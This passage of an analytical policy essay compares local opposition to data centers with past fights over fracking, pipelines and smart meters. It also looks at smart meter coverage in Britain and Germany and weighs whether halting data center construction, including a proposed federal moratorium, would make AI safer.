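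Fracking, which releases gas by cracking underground rock with high-pressure fluid, is the most common comparison. *Something Wired This Way Comes* (Zwick, 2026) draws on fieldwork with planners in five states and argues that data centers bring the same local burdens: heavy water use, constant noise, damaged roads and few permanent jobs. Zwick predicts that outright bans will provoke states to override them, while specific rules will last. The record so far is mixed. West Virginia did take away its counties' power to restrict data centers, but in 2025, before most local restrictions existed. New York and Texas instead ordered halts of their own.

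Fracking is a better comparison than smart meters for explaining why some towns welcome a project. In New York, residents were more likely to win a local fracking ban where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases, according to research that Miklian cites. The comparison is weaker on geography, because gas companies must drill where the gas is, while data center developers can look elsewhere. Schuller, who used to run Colorado's oil and gas association, describes another difference in *The Data Center Arc Isn't Fracking. It's Worse*. Oil and gas towns had generations of workers and landowners who defended the industry as part of who they were, but Schuller knows of nobody who identifies as "data center people". Schuller therefore expects opposition to data centers to be harder to overcome than opposition to fracking was. Schuller sells advice to companies facing this kind of opposition,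 but Heatmap's polling also found data centers less popular than any form of renewable energy.

The fight over the Keystone XL oil pipeline suggests that opponents can kill a famous project without stopping the industry. The pipeline was the target of a long campaign in Nebraska and never opened, but most fossil fuel development continued, and states mainly responded to local anger with stricter rules and sometimes higher taxes, Axios reports. A local dispute can attract people who live far away partly because the project represents a larger issue. Keystone represented climate change, and a data center can represent AI, but a smart meter represented little beyond the utility and the government. Pipelines are easier to block than data centers, however, because a pipeline must cross many places in a row and refusal in one of them can stop it, while one county's refusal rarely stops a company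 that needs only a single site.

Zweifel-Keegan prefers the comparison with a dispute over a high-voltage power line in Minnesota. Farmers there bore the costs of a system that gave them no particular benefit, which a history of the dispute calls the "sacrificial lamb problem". Once they decided that the commissions were against them, some began to shoot out insulators and topple transmission towers. The state sent troopers, and the line fell years behind schedule. The comparison suggests that people who lose faith in hearings may turn to sabotage. The meter cases barely suggest this, since few opponents went further than locking up their meters. Zweifel-Keegan had seen no such turn among data center opponents, whose success at the ballot box gives them little reason for it.

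Railroads suggest a different danger, overbuilding. The historian Richard White argues that the lines across the American West were built far ahead of demand and that many of the companies failed. If data centers follow the same course, the worst harm may come when the boom ends and other customers have to pay for power lines that nobody needs. Smart meters carried less of this risk because most went to homes that already had customers. But railroads are a poor guide to public opinion, because most citizens of the time were excited about them. The Native Americans who resisted faced the army, so a comparison with a zoning dispute is hard to defend.

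Wind farms are the best comparison for the siting of data centers. Opponents of both talk about farmland and a way of life. County restrictions on renewable energy tend to cluster near earlier ones, and restrictions on data centers might do the same. But public opinion on data centers no longer follows the pattern that wind research would predict, with broad support that weakens near the site. New Jersey voters opposed data centers almost as strongly in a neighboring county as in their own town.

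Smart meters are the best of these comparisons for cameras and welfare software, because only meters collect data about the people who object to them. They are also the best comparison for electricity bills, utility commissions, and companies that respond to distrust with brochures. Wind farms and fracking are better comparisons for where to put a data center.

### Do these comparisons pick their cases to fit?

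There is good reason to be suspicious of comparisons with fracking, because its history is so long and varied that writers easily find lessons to suit their arguments. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation urges the industry to promote its benefits and predicts that opponents of data centers will end up as embarrassed as opponents of fracking. Schuller uses the same history to warn companies of a long fight that they will need help with, and Zwick uses it to recommend planning rules.

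The smart meter comparison is also open to a charge of selection bias, because it starts with a technology that people are known to have resisted. Idaho's meters, which caused no organized opposition, appear in the literature mostly as a contrast. The AI cases have a similar bias, because journalists and courts examine welfare software that fails and rarely write about software that works. Miklian notes that a study that starts with a disputed data center also misses places that act before any dispute, as many counties with restrictions did.

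Two things reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hess's hypotheses are older than the AI disputes, so he could not have shaped them to fit, and the November votes partly contradicted the one about parties. Miklian's data cover every county in the country, including those where nothing happened. Nobody seems to have assembled similar data for smart meters. A list of every American utility that installed them, with the notice it gave, the fee it charged and the complaints it received, would show whether the well-known fights in California and Maine were typical or whether most customers accepted the meters without objecting.

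## How does public refusal weaken systems that safety depends on?

People who refuse a protective system may lose only their own protection, or they may also reduce everyone else's. The outcome depends on whether the system needs a minimum number of participants.

In some systems, each refusal removes only its own share of the benefit. If 10,000 homes with smart meters each cut their use by half a kilowatt when the grid is short of power, they free up five megawatts. If 1,000 of them drop out, the rest still free up 4.5 megawatts, and the thousandth refusal removes no more than the first. The effect is similar when a town cancels its police cameras, since other towns' cameras can still spot a stolen car.

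Other systems stop working below a certain level of participation. Suppose each person with a disease would infect five others if nobody were immune. If a vaccine protects 85% of people, each case leads to 0.75 new ones on average, and 100 cases shrink to about six after ten rounds of infection. If it protects 75%, each case leads to 1.25 new ones, and 100 cases grow to about 930. Refusal by the first 15% of people does little harm, but refusal by the next 10% causes an epidemic. A contact-tracing app falls in between, since its coverage drops faster than its number of users but doesn't suddenly collapse.

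### The British coverage target

The British government planned for a clean power system by 2030, in which clean sources would produce at least as much electricity in a typical year as Great Britain uses. Wind and sunshine vary, so the plan relies on customers shifting when they use power. The trade news site Current± reports that this flexible demand would have to reach 10 to 12 gigawatts, through smart charging of electric cars and shifts in household use. To be paid for shifting their use, customers need a meter that records when they use electricity, such as a smart meter.

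The National Energy System Operator, which runs the grid, advised that 86% to 90% of electricity meters would have to be working smart meters, according to the *Smart Metering Policy Framework* (2026), an impact assessment by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. At the end of 2025, large suppliers had about 29.6 million household electricity meters, of which about 20.6 million (70%) were working smart meters, about five to six million too few. By the end of June 2026 the share had reached 71%, according to *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026*, and the gap was about 4.4 to 5.6 million.

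The grid behaves more like the 10,000 homes than like vaccination, so it would not collapse if coverage reached 85% instead of 86%. If 88% coverage provides 11 gigawatts, each meter contributes about 420 watts on average. The department expects only about 78% of homes to have a smart meter by the end of 2030 if it does nothing more. At 78% coverage, meters would provide about 1.25 gigawatts less, and NESO would have to make up the difference with batteries, imported electricity or, as a last resort, gas plants. That would raise emissions and perhaps costs.

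Some refusals also affect the grid far more than others. An electric car charging at seven kilowatts can shift as much demand as about 17 average meters in this example. The government estimates that its owner can save up to £900 a year on a tariff that requires a smart meter, so car owners are probably less likely than most people to refuse one. Counting refused meters may therefore overstate how much refusal harms the grid.

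The 2030 target for clean power is now in doubt. In the October 2026 Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, made cheaper energy the government's first priority and called clean power key to it. The government did not explicitly drop any climate target (Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026*, 2026), but the Treasury would not say on the record whether the 2030 goal still stood (BusinessGreen's *Is clean power by 2030 dead?*, 2026). A week later the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, put electrification and lower bills first. Holder (2026), in *Miatta Fahnbulleh*, took this as a further sign that ministers were backing away from the pledge. A later date would give suppliers more time to reach 86%, but the grid will still need flexible demand.

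### How much of the gap is refusal?

Most British homes without a working smart meter have not firmly refused one. In a survey of 7,854 adults in May 2025, 18% of people without a smart meter said they never intended to get one. Those who said this represent about 6% of all households. The table combines that figure with the official count for June 2026, so the last two rows are estimates.

| Electricity meter in the home | Share of homes | Approximate number |
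|---|---|---|
| Smart and working | 71% | 21.0 million |
| Smart but not communicating | 3.8% | 1.1 million |
| Old, and the household never wants a smart one | 6% | 1.8 million |
| Old, for any other reason | 19% | 5.6 million |

If every household except the 6% that firmly refuse had a working smart meter, coverage would be 94%, comfortably above the target. But about one in 20 smart electricity meters doesn't communicate, which would reduce coverage to 89%, within NESO's range but below the top of it. Refusal at this level is therefore tolerable only if nearly everything else goes right.

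Large suppliers have carried out about a million household installations a quarter since 2022. The share that replaced an existing smart meter rose from 14% in early 2022 to 53% in the second quarter of 2026, leaving 503,000 new installations that quarter, for gas and electricity together. If half were for electricity and the pace doesn't change, suppliers will add about 4.5 million by the end of 2030, barely enough to reach 86% coverage even if every one keeps working. DESNZ estimates that the industry, which employs about 6,000 installers, needs around 1,000 more by 2028/29. It also found that the areas with the most installers over time had the highest coverage. In six local authorities, at least 79% of household electricity meters were smart in early 2025.

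Meters send their readings over mobile or long-range radio networks, which don't reach every home. According to DESNZ's *Smart metering policy framework post 2025* (2026), the company that runs the meter network was due to start connecting unreached homes through their own broadband in 2026. This requires the customer's consent, so some households will be able to refuse a smart meter for the first time. The 2G and 3G mobile networks will close by the end of 2033. About 12 million first-generation meters and a similar number of newer ones could lose their connection around then unless suppliers replace them or their communications units. Each replacement needs another visit, and a household that disliked its first meter may not book it.

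The official figures count a meter as working if it communicates with the supplier, but customers have a stricter test. *Fully Operational* (2026), a report by the consumer charity Citizens Advice, found that 36% of people with smart meters regularly have to send in readings themselves, and that smart meters were the most common reason for complaints to energy suppliers in 2026. It also found that satisfaction had fallen even though more meters were officially working. An earlier survey for the regulator Ofgem had found satisfaction rising, from 72% in July 2024 to 77% in July 2025. The trend may have reversed since then, or the two surveys may have measured different things.

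These causes overlap. In a 2024 Citizens Advice survey that DESNZ cites, 46% of people without a smart meter said negative media reports had put them off, and 21% said friends or family had had bad experiences. A faulty meter can therefore cost the program a neighbor's meter as well. Some of the meters that no longer communicate may also reflect refusal, since a supplier can sometimes fit a smart meter with its communications switched off for a customer who doesn't want one, according to Which?'s *Do I have to accept a smart meter?*

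Refusal isn't always permanent. When researchers went back to people who had said they would reject a smart meter in the next six months, 14% had since got one or tried to. British households have a right to refuse, but suppliers can pressure them through prices. MoneySavingExpert points out that some suppliers offer certain tariffs only to customers who have a smart meter or agree to get one. This may persuade people who were undecided, but it could also confirm the suspicions of those who think the meter is for the company's benefit.

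### Germany: the price of a safeguard

Germany, by contrast, put security requirements first, and its rollout stalled for years. Under a 2016 law, mandatory smart meter installation could begin only after the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had certified communication units from three independent manufacturers. The agency issued the first certificate in late 2018 and cleared the rollout to begin in early 2020.

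In March 2021 an administrative court in Münster suspended that decision in a case brought by a company that sold other meters. The judges found that the certified units did not meet the law's requirements for working with other equipment, and that the agency had no power to relax those requirements. Parliament changed the law that summer, and in 2023 it passed another law to restart the rollout, which dropped the rule about three manufacturers.

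By the end of June 2026, only 5.9% of German metering points had a smart meter, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Intelligente Stromzähler*, compared with 75% of British homes. The gap exists partly because Germany requires smart meters only for larger consumers and certain others, such as many owners of solar panels. Operators had completed 26.1% of the legally required installations (*Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026)). They are speeding up, and installed nearly 800,000 of the three million meters in the first half of 2026.

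Certification can't explain all of the remaining delay, because large operators are moving faster than small ones with devices that must meet the same standards. Jendrischik (2026), in *Smart-Meter-Rollout*, found 41 grid operators that had not installed any smart meters. Slow companies now seem to be the main problem, as they are in Britain.

Germany ended up with a well-protected system. All of the meter's communication with the outside world goes through a separate unit, called a gateway, which encrypts the readings, sends them only to companies entitled to receive them and keeps a log that the household can check. The gateway can also calculate a time-based bill, so detailed readings need not leave the home. This addresses the main privacy objection in Naperville and the Netherlands. The gateway's security also matters for the grid, because operators can use the same channel to reduce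 the power that car chargers and heat pumps draw, and an attacker who controlled many of these devices could destabilize the supply.

The court ruling achieved much less. It upheld the rule of law against an agency that had exceeded its powers, but the defect it found was mainly about compatibility, and parliament responded by changing the law. The case for the German delay therefore rests on the certification, whose value depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a rollout would save €500 million a year, so a two-year delay for certification costs €1 billion. If certification lowers the yearly chance of a €20 billion blackout by 0.5 percentage points, it is worth €100 million a year and recovers its cost in ten years. If it lowers the chance by 0.05 points, that takes a century. Nobody knows the true figures, and if no attack happens, there is no evidence of whether certification prevented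 one.

Moving quickly has drawbacks too. Britain put millions of smart meters in homes years before Germany did, and replacing smart meters now makes up more than half of its installers' household work. Some of these replacements would have been needed anyway, because mobile networks close and equipment wears out.

### Do officials hide more when they expect a fight?

An official who expects opposition has a motive to disclose less. If the withheld information comes out, opponents distrust the official more, and the next official has an even stronger motive to stay quiet. The disputes over Tucson's Project Blue and the PG&E manager who posted as "Ralph" are good evidence that exposed secrecy increases distrust.

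Evidence for the first step is thin. Ralph is the clearest case, since Devereaux would have had no reason to invent him without an organized opposition, but Devereaux was concealing his identity, not information about the meters. Amsterdam's late notice to its city council about the welfare model fits the theory but doesn't show that anybody delayed for that reason. The city also opened its records to journalists after the project had failed, when disclosure could only embarrass it.

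Data center developers usually explain their nondisclosure agreements by land prices and competition. Those reasons would apply even if every neighbor approved, so the agreements alone don't show that fear of opposition drives secrecy. A better test would be to compare counties near one that has just voted down a data center with similar counties farther away. If fear of opposition drives secrecy, officials in the nearby counties should sign more of these agreements after the vote and give less notice of hearings.

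### Threats and attacks

A few people have gone beyond refusal to threats and violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by a former member of Stop AI, a group that protests outside AI companies. Stop AI said it had expelled him after he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had itself warned the police.

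Two attacks followed in April 2026. Somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Days later, an attacker threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Police arrested a 20-year-old man over the second attack. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, condemned that attack and said the suspect had joined its online forum but had no role in the organization.

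These were the acts of individuals, and they reveal little about the millions of people who voted or spoke against data centers. But such acts can change how officials behave. A councilor who fears for a child's safety has a good reason to avoid a packed meeting or keep a home address private, and residents may see this as more secrecy. Violence also harms the campaigns by letting companies treat peaceful objectors as a security problem. Stop AI's warning to the police was therefore both right and in its own interest.

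### Refusal as a safety check

Refusal can also make people safer. When a system is dangerous, the people who refuse it may be the only ones with both a reason to object and the power to stop it. The Dutch rollout is the best example. The Senate's refusal led to a law with stronger privacy protections, and the grid operators later gave up the remote switch. Every Dutch household with a smart meter benefited, including the majority who never objected.

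American opt-outs achieved less for safety. They let individuals keep an old meter, but when 1% of customers opt out, the utility has little reason to redesign the meter for the other 99%. Refusal seems to produce a safer design when it threatens the whole program and reaches somebody who can change the design, but scattered refusals rarely do either.

Refusal is also a crude check, because people can refuse a safe system as easily as a dangerous one. Health was the leading objection to smart meters in the United States, though the evidence of harm was weak. The remote switch was a more plausible danger but got less attention. Safety reviewers can distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, but the company or agency that wants the system often commissions the review. People who can refuse a system don't need permission from that company or agency to object, although they may have to act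 on worse information.

Even the possibility of refusal can improve a system. British suppliers need a household's agreement to replace a meter that still works, so a reputation for faulty smart meters slows the rollout. Under a new DESNZ rule, suppliers must take all reasonable steps to get a disconnected smart meter working again within 90 days. One reason DESNZ gave was that leaving customers without smart services would undermine public confidence and make the rollout harder to complete. If the meters had been compulsory, ministers could have reached the same number of homes without having any meters repaired.

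## Does blocking data centers make AI safer?

The safety case for blocking data centers is that it would limit the computing power available for AI. Training an advanced model takes enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of specialized chips, and companies need more chips to test ideas and serve customers. With fewer data centers, progress should slow, giving legislators more time to write rules. Some opponents of a halt accept much of this. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, call computing the foundation of AI development and say that pausing data centers means pausing AI. They object because they think this would ration progress without gaining time for safety.

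The case also rests on the power residents have to vote on a rezoning or pack a council meeting, when hardly anyone outside the AI companies has a say in what they train. Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, quotes Taylor Frazier McCollum, who campaigned against a data center a mile from her home in Landover, Maryland. She said people had to use refusal "as a bit of leverage." Her petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and the county adopted a six-month moratorium.

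A county can bargain only over what it controls, such as land and noise, so it can win every concession it asks for without changing how the company tests its models. Congress could link construction to testing, and one bill in Congress would do so.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the House version. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or uses liquid cooling.

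The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met these conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective.
- Workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise household bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs.
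- Affected communities can approve or reject each data center.

The bill has no end date. *Resolved*, a 2026 guide for debaters, compares it with California's ban on new nuclear plants, which lasts until the federal government solves the problem of nuclear waste. That condition has gone unmet for decades. A later Congress could still repeal the data center halt without meeting any of the bill's conditions.

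The safety condition sets the bill apart from many state moratorium proposals, which focus on environmental and community effects, according to Mother Jones (2026). The bill quotes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, says a halt would give democracy "a chance to catch up." The AAUP, which represents American university professors, endorsed the bill for the safety of "local communities and humanity," and a national nurses' union also backs it.

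Many other supporters of a national halt have different priorities. In a June letter organized by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, more than 520 organizations asked Congress for a halt, according to the group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, wants a halt until data centers no longer harm "air, water, and power bills," according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

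Some AI company employees want to slow AI development by another route. By July, more than 1,200 had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could throttle AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, but both said they would want other countries to slow down too.

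The bill tries to address AI development in other countries by banning exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could meet all the conditions, so the ban would cut off allies as well as rivals. It would slow projects abroad that depend on American chips, but it couldn't stop China from building with its own.

The bill has not come close to passing. The House version had 15 sponsors in late August, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage two weeks later. But President Trump wants more data centers and could veto the bill, and overriding a veto requires a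 two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Republican support may come with different terms. On November 11, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates won't rise. A moratorium on those terms could end without anyone having reviewed an AI model. Congress might have a majority for stopping construction but not for testing AI.

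### How long is the delay?

Most restrictions are local for now, so companies can build elsewhere. Suppose restrictions stop 10% of the computing capacity that companies plan to build, and companies rebuild 70% of that in other places. The net loss is 3%. If total capacity triples every year, it grows by 3% in about ten days, so companies reach any given level about ten days late. In general, the delay in years is ln(1/(1 − loss)) divided by ln(yearly growth factor), which here is ln(1/0.97)/ln 3, or 0.028 years. In the first year the delay would be closer to seven days, because the restrictions reduce only new capacity.

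The 10% figure is probably too high for local restrictions. Miklian finds an adjusted gap of 7.9 percentage points in construction starts. Applied to the 110 projects under early restrictions, that gap comes to about nine of 898 projects, or 1%, and the true effect could be zero. This estimate counts projects instead of megawatts and leaves out developers whom the rules kept away.

The effect looks much larger in dollar totals, but the totals for both 2025 and early 2026 mix delays with cancellations, and developers announce a project's full cost even if they will spend it over many years. *Resolved* puts the value of projects that opposition delayed or blocked in the first quarter of 2026 at $130 billion, about a fifth of what the largest cloud companies planned to spend in the whole year.

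Planned capacity is uncertain. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, reports that about 1,800 projects were waiting for grid connections in Texas, requesting a total of 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. When the state surveyed 377 companies about their plans, 28 answered. Many of these projects will never be built, so blocking them would not delay anything.

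The other two assumptions are harder to check. No study has measured how much blocked capacity companies rebuild elsewhere. For growth, *Resolved* cites projections by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that imply American data centers' electricity use will rise by 13% to 27% a year between 2023 and 2028. Computing for AI grows faster than that, because newer chips do more calculations per kilowatt-hour and the projections include ordinary data centers. A growth rate of 25% is therefore a cautious low estimate.

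| Case | Planned computing stopped | Share rebuilt elsewhere | Yearly growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 70% | 3 times | 10 days |
| Based on Miklian's estimate | 1% | 70% | 3 times | 1 day |
| Nothing rebuilt | 10% | 0% | 3 times | 35 days |
| Slow growth | 10% | 70% | 1.25 times | 50 days |
| Halt on half the world's plans | 50% | 0% | 3 times | 230 days |

A delay of many months would require something like a national halt that companies couldn't escape by building abroad. Smaller losses could also add up if companies pay for next year's data centers out of this year's revenue, because each year's shortfall would shrink the next year's construction. At seven days a year, the delay would exceed a month after five years.

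To make AI safer, a halt also has to last. Texas lifted its pause on grid approvals in November, less than four months after Governor Abbott ordered it (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, had predicted this during the campaign. She has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, so developers have a few weeks to get approvals before then.

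A ten-day delay doesn't help a legislature that needs a year or two to write a law. The better argument for a halt is that it puts pressure on companies. A company that can't build until Congress passes a safety law has a reason to want one, and the concessions it will make to end the halt matter more than the delay. A county halt creates much less pressure than a national one because the company can build in another county.

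### Which computing would companies give up?

The estimate assumes that a loss of computing slows everything equally, but companies choose what to cut. Suppose a company expected to have 100 units of computing, 20 for developing its next model and 80 for serving customers. If restrictions took away three units, it could still use 20 for development and serve customers with 77. Customers would pay more or wait longer, and the new model would arrive on time. A small loss might therefore cause no delay in the most advanced systems, the ones that worry safety advocates.

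This objection weakens as companies lose more computing. They can't keep taking it away from customers, whose payments help fund new models. Researchers also need computing for the experiments that lead to better methods, so a deep cut would slow progress in software too. The Sanders bill would go further than local moratoria because its ban on upgrades would stop companies from putting faster chips into buildings they already have.

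A long halt risks a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. Chip makers and researchers would keep improving their products and methods during the halt, and companies might then combine several years of improvements in a short time. Regulators would lose the chance to learn from a series of slightly better models. Whether that is worse than no halt depends on what people do in the meantime. They will be better prepared for the jump if governments set up testing and researchers make AI easier to control.

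A unilateral halt also gives foreign competitors time to catch up. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and *Resolved* notes that Democratic senator John Fetterman took a similar view. Supporters of a halt can answer that racing is one of the dangers, since companies that fear losing have less time for safety work. The disagreement is largely about whether other countries would follow an American pause or exploit it, which nobody has tested.

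### Where blocked projects go

The best-known case of relocation began in Memphis, Tennessee, where residents fought a data center run by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affects the same people's air and water. The paper cites a news report about a $20 billion xAI data center in Mississippi. But xAI also has its data center in Memphis, so this may be more an expansion than a relocation.

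People draw opposite conclusions from the relocation of blocked data centers. Depp, who favors free markets, says governments shouldn't block any because a blocked facility goes elsewhere and takes its investment and taxes with it. AI Now sees relocation as a reason for a national halt.

Moving a data center from Tennessee to Mississippi changes very little for AI safety, because the same company runs the same kind of chips under the same federal law. A move abroad would matter more, because American inspectors and courts have less power there. *Resolved* lists places that could attract displaced projects, above all the Persian Gulf, where electricity costs about five or six cents per kilowatt-hour and governments have money to invest. One campus planned in Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts.

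None of its examples is a project that left the United States because of local opposition. Cheap power and state funding would attract companies to the Gulf even if every American town approved data centers. Some computing has to stay in the United States because laws require certain data to remain in the country and the military prefers computers on American soil. The evidence that local opposition pushes projects abroad is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it pushes them to another county. A national halt, however, would give companies a far stronger reason to leave than they have had so far.

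### Critics who also want AI regulated

Some people who want strict limits on AI opposed the Sanders bill from the start. They prefer alternatives such as domestic testing rules and a treaty against superintelligence, with international inspectors checking data centers much as they now check nuclear sites. They point out that a halt on construction doesn't specify how to test models. The bill requires a review before release but leaves a later law to determine who does the testing and what counts as a failure. Until then, companies could keep releasing new models using the data centers they already have.

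They also worry that if voters come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, or connect it with exaggerated complaints about water, Republicans may reject later laws that would do more for safety. Transformer's April 2026 newsletter *AI populism's safety problem* observed that the new populism about AI wasn't working out quite as traditional safety advocates might have hoped.

The November votes answer part of this well, since Republican towns voted against data centers too. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) adds that Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would support local moratoria. The idea of a halt is therefore not partisan, though this bill has been in the House. The bill's defenders can also argue that governments often start with an imperfect restriction and widen it later, and that campaigners should work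 where the public already has some power. Over the next few years, a halt could lead to stronger safety laws or use up the support for them, and the evidence so far fits either outcome.

Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that blocking construction is a tempting shortcut and would probably concentrate wealth further. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because existing data centers would become more valuable if nobody could build new ones, and most of them belong to the companies that campaigners want to restrain. Renting computing power would become more expensive, and universities and small firms would be the first to go without.

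### What companies' responses do to oversight

Some companies that face opposition or long waits for power have started to build their own power plants. Prime Data Centers, for example, has proposed a 450-megawatt data center beside a gas plant in Hanover Township, Pennsylvania. It says the site can run "behind the meter," which means the power doesn't have to pass through the utility's connection. This may help protect neighbors from higher bills, but a utility commission has fewer occasions to ask questions in public when it has no rates to set or new lines to approve.

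Ruddock reports that environmental groups in Memphis had to fly over xAI's site with a thermal camera to find out how many turbines were running without permits. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), residents already faced a high risk of cancer, and a community organization set up its own pollution monitoring. A remote site would have fewer neighbors to notice the turbines or pay for the flight.

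The GRID Act, a bill that Hawley sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own power source so that they don't raise household bills. Utility commissions would then have information on fewer data centers, though the bill would also make data centers publish their current and future utility use.

Developers can also avoid local opposition by building on federal land. The Energy Department has named four of its sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, and county zoning rules have little force there. But these sites also have guards, fences and long experience protecting nuclear secrets. If the main danger is theft of a powerful model, Savannah River may be safer than a business park, even though the neighbors have less say.

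Companies can also ask a higher level of government to overrule the towns that reject them. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the industry's election spending was among the best evidence that the moratorium movement was gaining ground. If that spending leads to laws that override local decisions, opponents would lose their leverage over noise and water without gaining any over AI. AI Now therefore wants any federal law to state that towns and states may set stricter rules.

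The Sanders bill would add some oversight. The energy secretary would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering topics such as its water and energy use, noise, wages and agreements with governments. Officials could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Energy use would give them a rough idea of how much computing a site can do. A safety regulator would also need to know what models a company is training there and how well it protects them from theft, but the reports would not have to include either.
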